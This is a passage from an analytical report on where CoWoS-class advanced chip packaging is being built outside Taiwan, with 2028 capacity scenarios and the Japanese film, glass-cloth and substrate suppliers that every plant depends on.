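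A finished building can be far from production. The structure of TSMC's second wafer fab in Phoenix was complete in 2025, but TSMC is aiming for volume production only in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

### Where each plant stands

A packaging line counts as CoWoS-class if it can connect HBM to a large processor die, using either an interposer or bridges. Intel's EMIB-T qualifies in principle, since SemiAnalysis calls it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators. The table also includes some plants that only stack memory or package simpler chips, because news reports often call that advanced packaging too.

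| Plant | Process | Stage reached | Dates | Cost | Planned output | CoWoS-class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, first plant | CoWoS and die stacking | Ground broken | Running before 2029 | Part of $265 billion | Undisclosed | Yes |
| TSMC, Phoenix, second plant | CoPoS, according to press reports | Announced | None from TSMC | Part of $265 billion | Undisclosed | Yes |
| TSMC, Arizona, later plants | Undisclosed | Announced | None | Part of $265 billion | Undisclosed | Probably |
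| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | Undecided, may include CoWoS | Ground broken | Built by mid-2027, producing by early 2028 | $7 billion | Undisclosed | Probably |
| Intel, Rio Rancho, New Mexico | EMIB and Foveros | Producing in volume | Opened January 2024 | $3.5 billion | Undisclosed | Yes, if customers qualify EMIB-T there |
| Intel, Penang, Malaysia | EMIB and Foveros | Building 99% complete in December 2025 | Originally due in 2024 | Part of $7 billion | Undisclosed | Possibly |
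| Amkor, Songdo, South Korea | Silicon interposers | Producing in volume | Running now | Undisclosed | About 20,000 wafers a month across Amkor, end of 2026 | Yes |
| Samsung, South Korea | I-Cube | Producing | Running now | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | Interposers on glass panels | Pilot line | Volume production planned for 2028 | Partly state-funded | Undisclosed | Not yet |
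| TSMC, Ibaraki, Japan | Research | Open | Since 2022 | ¥37 billion | None | No |
| ASE, Penang, Malaysia | Mostly ordinary packaging | Producing in volume | Newest building opened in 2025 | $300 million | Undisclosed | No |
| Amkor, Bac Ninh, Vietnam | Small multi-chip modules, memory | Producing in volume | Opened October 2023 | $1.6 billion | Up to 3.6 billion units a year | No |
| Micron, Singapore | HBM stacking | Ground broken January 2025 | Due to start in 2026 | $7 billion | Undisclosed | No |
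| Silicon Box, Singapore | Small dies on panels | Producing | Opened July 2023 | $2 billion | Undisclosed | Not shown with HBM |

The volume lines outside Taiwan that come closest to CoWoS are in South Korea and New Mexico. None of the Arizona plants, which get most of the attention, has reached the third stage.

The output column is mostly empty because owners prefer to publish investment totals, floor space and job numbers, none of which can be converted into wafers per month. The owner of a $7 billion campus could spend most of that money on CoWoS tools or hardly any.

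### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC has moved up its schedule for packaging in Arizona by about two years. An early report by the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, relayed in EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground on U.S. Advanced Packaging Plants in 2028*, put the start of construction in 2028. A later MoneyDJ report, covered in DQIndia's *TSMC reportedly fast-tracks US packaging plants for 2H26 construction, 2028 production*, put it in the second half of 2026, with production by 2028. TSMC (2026) said on its January 2026 earnings call that it was applying for permits, and by April it was building.

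The best evidence for an opening date is also from April, when Reuters (Nellis and Cherney) quoted TSMC executive Kevin Zhang as saying that the company aimed to have both CoWoS and 3D-IC (stacked dies) in Arizona "before 2029". This is firmer than the press reports because Zhang was speaking on the record about a plant already under construction. But "before 2029" could mean December 2028, and the "capability" Zhang promised could be a single working line.

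TSMC seems to have hurried because its American wafer fabs were getting ahead of its packaging. According to a Liberty Times story relayed by TrendForce, TSMC could no longer wait for a new packaging site outside its existing campus, so it was expected to use plot P6 on the campus. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that a TSMC spokesperson confirmed "the initial stages of construction". It adds that the whole Arizona building programme, then smaller than it is now, already extended beyond 2030.

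The planned process changed along with the date. EMSNow reported that the plants would probably start with SoIC rather than CoWoS. SoIC is TSMC's method for bonding dies directly on top of each other, and AMD already uses it in mass production. But a plant that offered only SoIC could not place HBM beside a processor, so accelerators would still have to go to Taiwan.

In DQIndia's later version, the first plant does both SoIC and chip-on-wafer, the step that joins dies to the interposer, and the second specialises in CoPoS, the panel process. DQIndia gives 2028 as the date for both plants, but TSMC is unlikely to run CoPoS commercially in Arizona before it has done so in Taiwan, so 2030 is a safer date for the second. EMSNow also describes the second plant as meant for demand after 2030, so only the first is likely to add capacity in the next few years.

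It isn't clear how many packaging plants TSMC will eventually have in Arizona. TSMC lists six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as current plans, with more fabs and packaging plants to follow under the $100 billion it added in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts four additional facilities, for a total of 12. On the July call, Wei estimated "probably additional four or more" and agreed that the number included both wafer fabs and packaging plants. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a range of six to more than ten wafer fabs but no number for packaging plants.

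Two analysts on that call asked for a timetable for the new money. Wei said TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, because the timing depended on the market and customer demand. The $265 billion shows that TSMC intends to keep building in Arizona, but it can't be used to estimate packaging capacity for any particular year.

### What TSMC announced on 4 December 2026

On 4 December TSMC held a ceremony in Phoenix for its fifth wafer fab and its new South Campus. The two campuses cover 2,000 acres, according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026). Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) lists processes from 4 nanometres to the future A14, "supported by on-site advanced packaging in the US".

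Early construction work on the first packaging fab started in 2026, according to the announcement as reported by GeekRadar, so the phrase above could wrongly suggest that packaging is already running. The announcement did not specify which packaging lines would handle which chips, or when. The fifth fab and A14 in Arizona also have no production dates. Zhang's "before 2029" is still the only date from TSMC for CoWoS in Arizona.

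The ceremony also caused confusion about the size of the investment. President Trump put it at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that the official figure was still $265 billion, including the $100 billion from July. Anyone adding up announcements could easily count the same plants twice.

Tool deliveries will show whether Zhang's goal is realistic well before the deadline. If the plant needs about a year to go from first tools to volume production, as in Chiayi, the tools have to start arriving around the end of 2027. If the building were still empty in the spring of 2028, Arizona would be unlikely to package many accelerators that year.

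### Amkor in Peoria and Intel in New Mexico

Amkor's Arizona packaging plant should be ready before TSMC's. On its October 2025 earnings call (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025), TSMC discussed its plans for two packaging plants in Arizona and mentioned a partner that was already building. Amkor's campus is in Peoria, a suburb northwest of Phoenix. Nellis and Cherney report that Amkor is working with Apple and Nvidia and expects to complete the factory by mid-2027.

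In October 2024 TSMC and Amkor signed a memorandum that named CoWoS and InFO, the process TSMC uses for Apple's phone chips, as possible technologies for Peoria. In April 2026 Zhang said that technical discussions were continuing and that there were "still some moving parts". In June the companies signed a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *TSMC and Amkor Forge Decade-Long Partnership to Strengthen US Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026). The trade site AnySilicon describes the agreement as an expansion of the 2024 memorandum.

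TSMC's ten-year agreement with Amkor suggests that TSMC expects to need Amkor even after its own plants open. But TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026) describes the agreement as a framework for purchases, which is weaker than an order for a set number of wafers. TSMC is also the buyer, so a designer whose chips reach Amkor's Peoria plant through TSMC still depends on TSMC, even though the work has left Taiwan. The plant would be a more independent alternative if designers could also book it directly. LaPedus, in *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership*, notes that the two companies are developing their Arizona bases separately, so Amkor may be able to keep some capacity for its own customers.

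It is unknown how much of Amkor's Peoria plant will do CoWoS-class work. When Amkor announced the project in 2023, Apple said it would be the plant's first and largest customer. Apple's phone processors don't need HBM, and a line set up for them would need new tools and qualification before it could switch to accelerators.

Intel makes wafers in Chandler, Arizona, but does its large-scale American packaging in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, where it opened a factory in January 2024 after investing $3.5 billion. So the United States already has a volume packaging line that uses silicon bridges, although Intel has mainly used it for its own products.

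Intel's Rio Rancho plant could become important sooner than any in Arizona because its building and many of its tools are already in place. But Intel has not yet shown that it can package large accelerators there in volume for outside customers. SemiAnalysis expects Google to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging in its ninth-generation TPU, which would be such a product. In 2026 Intel presented an EMIB-T test package holding about two reticles' worth of silicon, far less than a flagship accelerator would need, though it has since begun making a much larger one.

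### Why Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan

TSMC's first Phoenix fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple and Nvidia buy chips from it. Nellis and Cherney report that many of those chips must then go to Taiwan for packaging.

An Nvidia processor die made in Phoenix crosses the Pacific before it becomes part of a usable accelerator. TSMC packages it in Taiwan with high-bandwidth memory, much of which comes from South Korea, and the packaged chip then goes to a server factory in Asia, Mexico or the United States. It can end up back in the United States, in an American data centre.

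Flying the wafers costs very little. A bare 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams. Suppose a protective box holding 25 wafers weighs 10 kilograms and air freight costs $20 a kilogram. In the earlier one-month example, each wafer had 40 good dies, enough for 20 accelerators, so the box carries silicon for 500 accelerators. Shipping it costs $200, or 40 cents per accelerator. The journey adds a few days to a production process that takes around 16 weeks.

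Chip designers would not pay much to avoid the round trip to Taiwan for packaging. The reason to end it is the risk that Taiwan could be cut off. The Phoenix fab could still make processor dies, but most of the accelerator dies would have nowhere to be packaged. An American wafer fab therefore offers little protection against a blockade of Taiwan, at least for AI chips, unless there is also packaging in the United States.

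The amount of Arizona silicon flown to Taiwan for packaging will probably grow before it shrinks, unless TSMC reserves its new wafers for phone chips and others with simpler packages. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that TSMC planned to start moving equipment into its second Phoenix fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into its third in September 2027. The second fab should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at least a few months before Amkor's plant opens and possibly more than a year before TSMC's own packaging plant does.

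Once Amkor's Peoria plant opens, dies can stay in Arizona if the plant both joins them to interposers and mounts the resulting modules on substrates. But TSMC could use the plant only for the second step, as it already uses some outside packagers in Taiwan. The dies would then still have to fly to Taiwan to be joined to their interposer and memory, and fly back to Peoria to be finished.

The reported plan for TSMC's first plant would fit either arrangement. If TSMC's plant does the chip-on-wafer step and Amkor's does the substrate step, the two together could finish an accelerator, but only once both are ready. That would mean waiting for TSMC's plant, due "before 2029", so Amkor's early start would help less than it seems to.

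The Arizona plants will also need interposers and memory. GlobalFoundries plans to start ramping up US production of interposers for TSMC in the first half of 2028. That would suit the Arizona plants well, although neither company has publicly tied the deal to them. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack HBM, with production also planned for 2028. If either project is late, the Arizona plants can import the parts. A CoWoS line in Phoenix that used interposers from Taiwan would remove the need to send chips there and back for packaging, but if Taiwan stopped supplying interposers, the line would stop once its stocks ran out.

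Finally, Arizona needs enough packaging capacity to match its chip output. If TSMC used 10,000 wafers a month in Phoenix for accelerator dies, at 20 accelerators per wafer, it would produce enough dies for 200,000 accelerators. A 300-millimetre interposer wafer holds nine packages of 5.5 reticles each, so at a 98% yield Arizona would need about 22,700 interposer wafers a month to package them all, more than twice the number of accelerator wafers. A small first packaging line would allow some products to be made entirely in Arizona, but the rest would still have to be flown out for packaging.

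Server processors will compete for the same lines. AMD's newest ones already take up CoWoS wafers. AMD says it plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on TSMC's 2-nanometre process in Arizona, GeekRadar reports. TSMC expects to start volume production on that process there by the end of the decade.

### Japan has research and a pilot line

TSMC opened a packaging research centre in Tsukuba, Japan, in 2022. The centre cost about ¥37 billion, of which the Japanese government paid roughly half. It develops materials and methods with Japanese suppliers, whose products packagers everywhere use. It has a clean room and equipment but doesn't fill customers' orders, so it adds no production capacity. It could help a later plant start up faster, since some of the engineers and suppliers would already have worked together.

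TSMC has not confirmed a CoWoS plant in Japan. Reuters reported in March 2024 that it was considering one, but that discussions were at an early stage and it had not decided on a size or timetable. As of its October 2026 call, TSMC planned a second wafer fab in Japan that would make 3-nanometre chips from 2028, according to 张. If that fab makes accelerator dies and TSMC builds no packaging nearby, those dies will also have to make a round trip for packaging, though a much shorter one.

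Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022 to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan, is trying to make and package chips in one place. Its wafer fab is in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, and its packaging pilot line is next door in a building owned by Seiko Epson. In December 2025 it showed a prototype interposer made on a glass panel 600 millimetres square. It plans volume production in 2028.

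Rapidus's plan is ambitious because its panel has nearly four times the area of the 310-millimetre panels that TSMC, which has years of experience with large packages, intends to start with. Rapidus is also ramping up its first wafer process. Its pilot line has tools installed, so it is technically further along than anything in Arizona, but the line was built to prove a method, and Rapidus may need to replace it with larger equipment before it can supply anyone in volume. It would be unwise to count on Rapidus for accelerator packaging by 2028, though it could matter in the early 2030s if large glass panels work.

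### Southeast Asia mostly does ordinary packaging

Malaysia is the most likely place in Southeast Asia for CoWoS-class work, because of Intel. In 2021 Intel said it would invest $7 billion there over ten years, including an advanced packaging factory in Penang that was supposed to start production in 2024. At the end of 2025, Malaysia's government said the factory was 99% complete. Intel's older factories in Penang and nearby Kulim have assembled and tested its processors for decades, so trained workers are easier to find there than in Arizona.

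If Intel uses the new factory for EMIB-T, Malaysia could have a large accelerator packaging line without TSMC's help. But Intel could instead use the factory for laptop and server processors, which it makes in far larger numbers.

ASE's operation in Penang cannot package AI accelerators. The company's interposer lines are in Taiwan, and most of the work in Penang is still packaging chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment. ASE opened another building there in 2025 as part of a $300 million expansion, and it talks about demand from AI. It can truthfully say that Penang serves AI, because AI data centres use many of these ordinary parts, for example to manage power.

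Amkor's factory in Bac Ninh, near Hanoi, has approval to make up to 3.6 billion units a year, mostly small modules that combine several simple chips, along with memory packages. By comparison, TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 would make around 14 million packages a year if every package were 5.5 reticles in size. Amkor could add interposer work in Vietnam later, but its published plans are to do that work elsewhere.

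Singapore does work that accelerators need but does not assemble them. Micron is building a $7 billion plant there to stack memory dies into HBM. Silicon Box, a start-up with a $2 billion factory, joins small dies on large panels, but it has not shown that it can attach HBM to a reticle-sized processor in volume. I-Connect007's *GlobalFoundries Partners with A\*STAR to Accelerate Advanced Packaging Innovation* describes a research partnership with Singapore's national research agency. The partnership could eventually lead to production, as could TSMC's centre in Ibaraki, but it does not establish a packaging plant.

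### South Korea already has working lines

South Korea already has advanced packaging plants, so it gets less attention than countries announcing their first. Amkor does most of its interposer work in Songdo, a district of Incheon, and Samsung does its I-Cube packaging in South Korea, where it also has memory and processor fabs. A chip designer who wanted packaging outside Taiwan today would probably start with one of these two companies.

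Songdo may also help Intel. Korean press reports in late 2025 said Intel was having EMIB packages assembled there, after it and Amkor agreed to work together earlier that year. If that work continues, Amkor will have experience with both interposers and bridges by the time Peoria opens, and could send engineers from one site to the other. Customers could also qualify their packages at Songdo before the American lines are ready, although they would have to repeat some tests after moving production.

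### How much capacity could be outside Taiwan in 2028

Among the Arizona plans, only TSMC's first plant and Amkor's campus have dates, and neither company has published its planned output. Morgan Stanley forecasts that TSMC will reach 260,000 wafers per month by the end of 2028, with most of that year's increase of 60,000 in Arizona. It forecasts roughly 55,000 each for ASE (with SPIL) and Amkor.

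In the most favourable case, the whole increase is in Arizona, all of Amkor's lines are outside Taiwan, and all of ASE's are inside. In the other case, every expansion outside Taiwan slips by a year, so at the end of 2028 TSMC has nothing running in Arizona and Amkor has only the capacity it had planned for the end of 2027. That is 37,500 if Amkor's planned growth from 20,000 at the end of 2026 is steady.

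| Wafers per month, end of 2028 | On time | A year late |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Taiwan | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| ASE and SPIL in Taiwan | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| TSMC in Arizona | 60,000 | 0 |
| Amkor outside Taiwan | 55,000 | 37,500 |
| Total | 370,000 | 292,500 |
| Share outside Taiwan | 31% | 13% |

About 12–15% of capacity is outside Taiwan at the end of 2026, counted the same way. A one-year delay would therefore leave the share roughly where it is now.

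The on-time figure is probably too high. TSMC would have to install 60,000 wafers per month of capacity in Arizona by the end of the year it hopes to open its first plant there. It added slightly less than that across all its sites in 2024 and 2025 combined. If "most" of the 2028 increase means just over half, or about 30,000, the share outside Taiwan falls to 23%. If TSMC adds only 15,000 in Arizona and the rest in Taiwan, the share is 19%. Even 15,000 would about equal TSMC's worldwide CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023.

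A one-year delay is also a modest assumption. When Amkor announced its Arizona plant in 2023, it expected to be ready for production within two to three years, so a start in early 2028 would be more than a year late. Intel's factory in Penang missed its original date by at least as much. TSMC has brought forward its packaging schedule in Arizona, but it is far easier for a company to break ground early than to get a customer to qualify the plant sooner.

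Taiwan's share of output over all of 2028 would be higher than its December share, because new lines contribute for only part of the year. If every line grows steadily between year-ends, plants outside Taiwan would produce 23% of the year's wafers in the on-time case and 10% in the delayed one.

These estimates leave out Intel, Samsung and mainland China, and including Intel could change them most. Adding Intel capacity outside Taiwan equivalent to 30,000 CoWoS wafers of accelerator packaging a month would raise the share outside Taiwan to 36% if the other plans were on time and 21% if they were late. The 30,000 is only an illustration, since Intel has not published an equivalent and its wafers hold bridges instead of interposers.

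TSMC's expansion in Taiwan lowers the share of packaging capacity outside it. The company plans 13 wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, 张 reports. The next phase at Chiayi covers roughly 90 hectares, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. The surrounding town of Taibao is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026). If Arizona were delayed and TSMC added the missing 60,000 wafers per month in Taiwan instead, only 11% of capacity would be outside Taiwan.

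For a buyer worried about losing access to Taiwan, the number of wafers matters more than the share. Even in the delayed case, Amkor's 37,500 wafers per month would equal TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024. That would be far too little for every designer in 2028, but it could supply a few priority customers, provided they had already qualified their chips there and could still get processor dies from outside Taiwan.

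## The materials and tools that every packaging plant must buy

A packaging plant in Arizona has to buy its materials and machines from much the same companies as TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and many of those companies are Japanese. A chip designer that no longer needed Taiwan could be just as dependent on a Japanese maker of film or glass cloth if that supplier would take a long time to replace.

For the machines in the table, the fourth column gives the time from order to delivery.

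| Input | Main suppliers | Estimated share | Time to add capacity | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Over 95% (2026) | About four years from the start of construction | Rival films seeking qualification |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo (Japan) | About 90% (2026) | About two years | Cloth from Taiwan Glass and others, glass-core substrates |
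| Finished substrates | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB (Taiwan), Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | Ibiden perhaps over half for AI servers (2026) | Two to four years | Each other |
| Grinding and dicing machines | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Disco about 70% or more (mid-2020s) | At least seven to nine months | Each other |
| Bonding machines | Besi (Netherlands), ASMPT (Singapore), Hanmi (South Korea) | Different leader for each type | At least seven to nine months | Each other, for most jobs |
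| Test equipment | Advantest (Japan), Teradyne (United States) | Advantest over half (2024) | At least seven to nine months | Each other, with new test programs |

### Film and glass cloth

The substrate under an accelerator starts as a core, a stiff sheet of resin reinforced with woven glass. The manufacturer laminates a thin insulating film onto both faces, drills tiny holes through the film with a laser, and plates copper wiring onto the surface and into the holes. It then repeats these steps for each additional layer.

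Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage* describes AI substrates growing past 100 millimetres on a side, with 20 to more than 40 layers. It estimates that one AI chip uses about ten times as much film as a PC chip. Size explains much of that, since a 100-millimetre square has over six times the area of a 40-millimetre one. Extra layers also lower yield. If each layer comes out right 99% of the time, 82% of 20-layer substrates work, but only 67% of 40-layer ones.

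Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company better known for MSG, launched the film in 1999 and now makes nearly all of it. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) cites an estimate that the company has more than 95% of the market. GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)* puts 98.66% of production in Japan. Ajinomoto plans to start building a third film plant in 2028 and open it in 2032. It is already expanding, and TrendForce reported in April 2025 that it aimed to raise capacity by 50% by 2030.

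Even so, the shortages of 2025 and 2026 did not involve film. Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said in June 2026 that by the company's forecasts its present capacity could meet demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026).

The glass cloth in the substrate's core was the problem. Large accelerators need T-glass, which expands about half as much when heated as the ordinary E-glass in cheaper chips' substrates, so the package bends less. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) gives Nittobo, a Japanese textile and glass company, about 90% of the T-glass market.

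Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* explains why T-glass is hard to make. The glass is rich in silica and melts at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, in special electric furnaces. The manufacturer must then draw it into yarn and weave the yarn into an extremely thin cloth. Nittobo has its own glass recipe and a cheaper method for going straight from melt to yarn, which competitors have struggled to copy.

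### The shortages of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Taiwan's substrate makers expected T-glass supply to fall 10–20% short of demand in 2026, according to Wang's *IC substrate shortage to persist in 2026*. Prices for T-glass cloth rose 20–30%. Delivery times for copper-clad laminates, the boards made from it, rose from the usual 8–10 weeks to more than 20, and an analyst at the brokerage Yuanta told Tom's Hardware that suppliers had stopped quoting lead times.

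The shortage then spread to finished substrates. By April 2026, the Taiwanese makers Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB had sold out of high-end substrates, according to Wang's *AI chip rivalry escalates*. Counterpoint expected a 20% supply gap and price rises of 3–5% a quarter in the first half of the year, with no output from new plants until 2027.

Big accelerator designers seem to have suffered least. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026, according to a circuit-board executive cited in TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a press conference that his company had secured everything it needed, from packaging to cables. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for cloth, and DIGITIMES (2026) reported in January that memory makers were running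 short too.

When the largest customers book supply in advance, a shortage becomes much worse for everyone else. Suppose buyers want 100 units of cloth, suppliers can make 85, and the largest customers have booked 60. The remaining buyers want 40 units and get 25, so a 15% shortage overall is a 38% shortage for them. A new chip designer or a government-backed project would be in that group.

The table shows the main additions to capacity. Japanese fiscal years start in April, so "fiscal 2029" ends in March 2030.

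| Company | Addition | Cost | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nittobo | New cloth plant in Fukushima | ¥15 billion | Mid-2027 |
| Nittobo | Output in Taiwan doubled from 2025 | Part of ¥80 billion | March 2028 |
| Nittobo | T-glass capacity 3.6 times that of fiscal 2025 | A further ¥20 billion | Fiscal 2029 |
| Ibiden | Substrates at two plants in Gifu | ¥500 billion | From fiscal 2027 |
| Ibiden | More substrates, mainly for CPUs | ¥151 billion | From 2029 |
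| Ibiden | Substrates for GPUs | ¥171.5 billion | Fiscal 2030 |

Nittobo announced the Fukushima plant in September 2025 and aims to triple its T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027, so new cloth takes about two years to arrive (Wang and Strom, *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*). Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved slightly later. Bilal Hachemi, an analyst at the research firm Yole, told Tom's Hardware that supply would not catch up before the second half of 2027. By June 2026, the shortage was expected to last through all of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*).

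It could last longer than that. In August Nittobo planned to triple its capacity between the years ending March 2026 and March 2029. Morgan Stanley forecasts that TSMC's CoWoS capacity will grow 3.7-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, and phones and memory also need T-glass. Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough". *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that the company has since added the ¥20 billion in the table, but the extra cloth comes a year later.

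Substrate plants are taking longer to start production than they used to. In April 2021, Ibiden expected first production within 2023, according to its *Announcement of capital on investment plan for IC packaging substrate* (2021). The plant for GPU packaging materials that it announced on 30 November 2026 will not start until April 2030 at the earliest, according to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026).

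On the same day Ibiden also talked about four new buildings at about ¥500 billion each, to open after 2030, reports 박 (2026), in *日 이비덴, AI 반도체 기판에 2조엔 투자 추진…공장동 4개 신설*. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates*, points out that the ¥2 trillion total is only an estimate so far. (The same article is the source for Ibiden's share in the first table. It says only that the company is "believed" to have more than half of the market, so that number is soft.)

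Customers are funding part of Ibiden's ¥500 billion programme and paying in advance, which gives them a claim on the output. Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have locked in substrate capacity through 2028 and are pressing to secure more for 2029 and 2030, according to *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026).

A new packaging plant's access to substrates depends mainly on whose chips it packages. If Nvidia sends work to Amkor in Arizona, it can also send some of the substrates it has reserved. A plant built for a chip designer with no reservations could have every machine installed in 2028 but very few substrates.

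### Machines arrive sooner than materials

In July 2026, packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive after being ordered, Chen reported. In late October, Tom's Hardware put the wait at eight months and said it was getting longer. An order placed now would therefore arrive between July and September 2027. If a new plant using that equipment then matched the pace of TSMC's Chiayi plant, it would reach volume production by about mid-2028.

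Film and cloth go into every package, so if their supplier stops shipping, existing plants stop production once their stocks run out. But if a machine supplier stops shipping, a plant can keep using the bonders it has, at least until it needs spare parts.

Disco, a Japanese company, makes most of the world's wafer grinders and dicing saws. It also sells the grinding wheels and blades for them, which wear out and need replacing. Its main rival, Tokyo Seimitsu, is also Japanese, so switching to it would do little for a buyer worried about depending on Japan.

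Bonding machines come from more countries. Besi and ASMPT both sell equipment for placing dies in packages like CoWoS. Besi is strongest in hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder and is required for TSMC's SoIC but not for CoWoS. Hanmi leads in the machines that stack memory dies into HBM, but in 2025 its largest customer, SK Hynix, also started buying from Hanwha Semitech, a newer Korean rival.

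Advantest and Teradyne supply most of the testers for advanced chips. A designer that switches between them has to rewrite its test program and check that both machines pass and fail the same chips. Switching is a nuisance for a chip already in production, but much less so for a new one. A buyer outside Japan that plans ahead therefore has an American alternative to Advantest.

Equipment makers seem to have little power to dictate terms or refuse TSMC, because rivals may undercut them. In July they were waiting for TSMC to divide up its 2027 orders, and Chen reported fears that the delay would set off price-cutting.

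### How to spot a false chokepoint

A company can have 95% of a market because nobody else can make the product, or because nobody else has found it worth the effort. The market share is the same in both cases, but the second kind of dominance may not last long once a determined buyer needs an alternative.

Build-up film could easily be the second kind. GII estimates the whole market at $514 million in 2024. A rival that won a tenth of it would have sales of about $51 million, before any discount to attract customers.

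Customers would also gain little from switching. If a new film were 20% cheaper and every buyer in the world switched, together they would save about $100 million a year. With $10,000 of parts in each package, as in the earlier example, a bad batch of film that ruined 10,000 accelerators would wipe out that saving. By the earlier estimate, TSMC can now make more than a million packages a month, so 10,000 is less than 1% of one month's output. A sensible purchasing manager would not take that risk to save money on film, so Ajinomoto's share would stay at 95% even if several chemical companies could make an equally good film.

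So the share isn't much use on its own. It is more informative to see what happens when buyers badly want another supplier.

T-glass cloth has been scarce since 2025, even though some of the richest companies in the world want more of it. They can afford new factories, since the Fukushima plant costs about $100 million, less than TSMC's planned capital spending for a single day in 2026. But Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese companies have had yields too low to make much difference, and in August 2026 DIGITIMES found that usable supply was still concentrated in Nittobo and a few others. This barrier looks more like a delay of a few years than a permanent monopoly. DIGITIMES also describes a second supply chain forming around Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech, whose new capacity will add usable supply only after yields improve and customers approve the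 cloth. The Taiwanese trade publisher CENS reports that Taiwan Glass is already certified for low-expansion cloth and is expanding from four high-grade production lines to twelve.

Film hasn't had a comparable test, because it hasn't been scarce. The closest is in China, where Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in August 2026 that it would cut their supply by 30% (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). The time Chinese substitutes take to qualify will be better evidence about the barrier than any estimate of market share.

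Prices are a poor guide to these suppliers' market power, as they were for TSMC. TechNews' *激進投資機構看好味之素壟斷地位，喊 ABF 應調漲逾 30%* (2026) reports that Ajinomoto's electronic materials business made an operating profit of ¥54.6 billion on sales of ¥100.7 billion in the year to March 2026, and that the investment firm Palliser Capital thinks it should raise film prices by more than 30%. Ajinomoto says it would rather expand. Nittobo also plans no further price increases for T-glass. Such restraint could help a supplier protect its position for another decade, because cheap and plentiful film gives customers even less reason to pay for a rival's development work.

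Even a material that can be replaced can disrupt production for a while, because a new film needs approval from the substrate maker, then the packager, then the chip designer. The reliability tests take months even if the film passes the first time.

### Whether the chokepoint is moving to Japan

Higher profits don't necessarily give materials suppliers more control, although claims that power is moving upstream often start from profits. Wang (2026), in *Ajinomoto rides advanced packaging boom as ABF demand surges*, describes advanced packaging as shifting value towards specialised materials. AsiaAI.FYI goes further in *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026) and expects pricing power to move to Japanese suppliers over the next 12 to 18 months. These materials businesses are still small. Nittobo's whole electronic materials business had outside sales of ¥14.6 billion, or roughly $90 million,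 in one quarter (*Consolidated Financial Results for the First Three Months of the Fiscal Year*, 2026).

A better argument for the claim is that Japan leads in film, glass cloth, grinding and dicing, and probably also in the best substrates and testers. Replacing film or cloth would take years, and a plant in Arizona, South Korea or Malaysia needs both.

TSMC's plants in Taiwan have always needed these inputs too. As packaging spreads, a buyer therefore depends less on Taiwan but about as much on Japan as before. Japan becomes more important relative to Taiwan, but it gains no new power.

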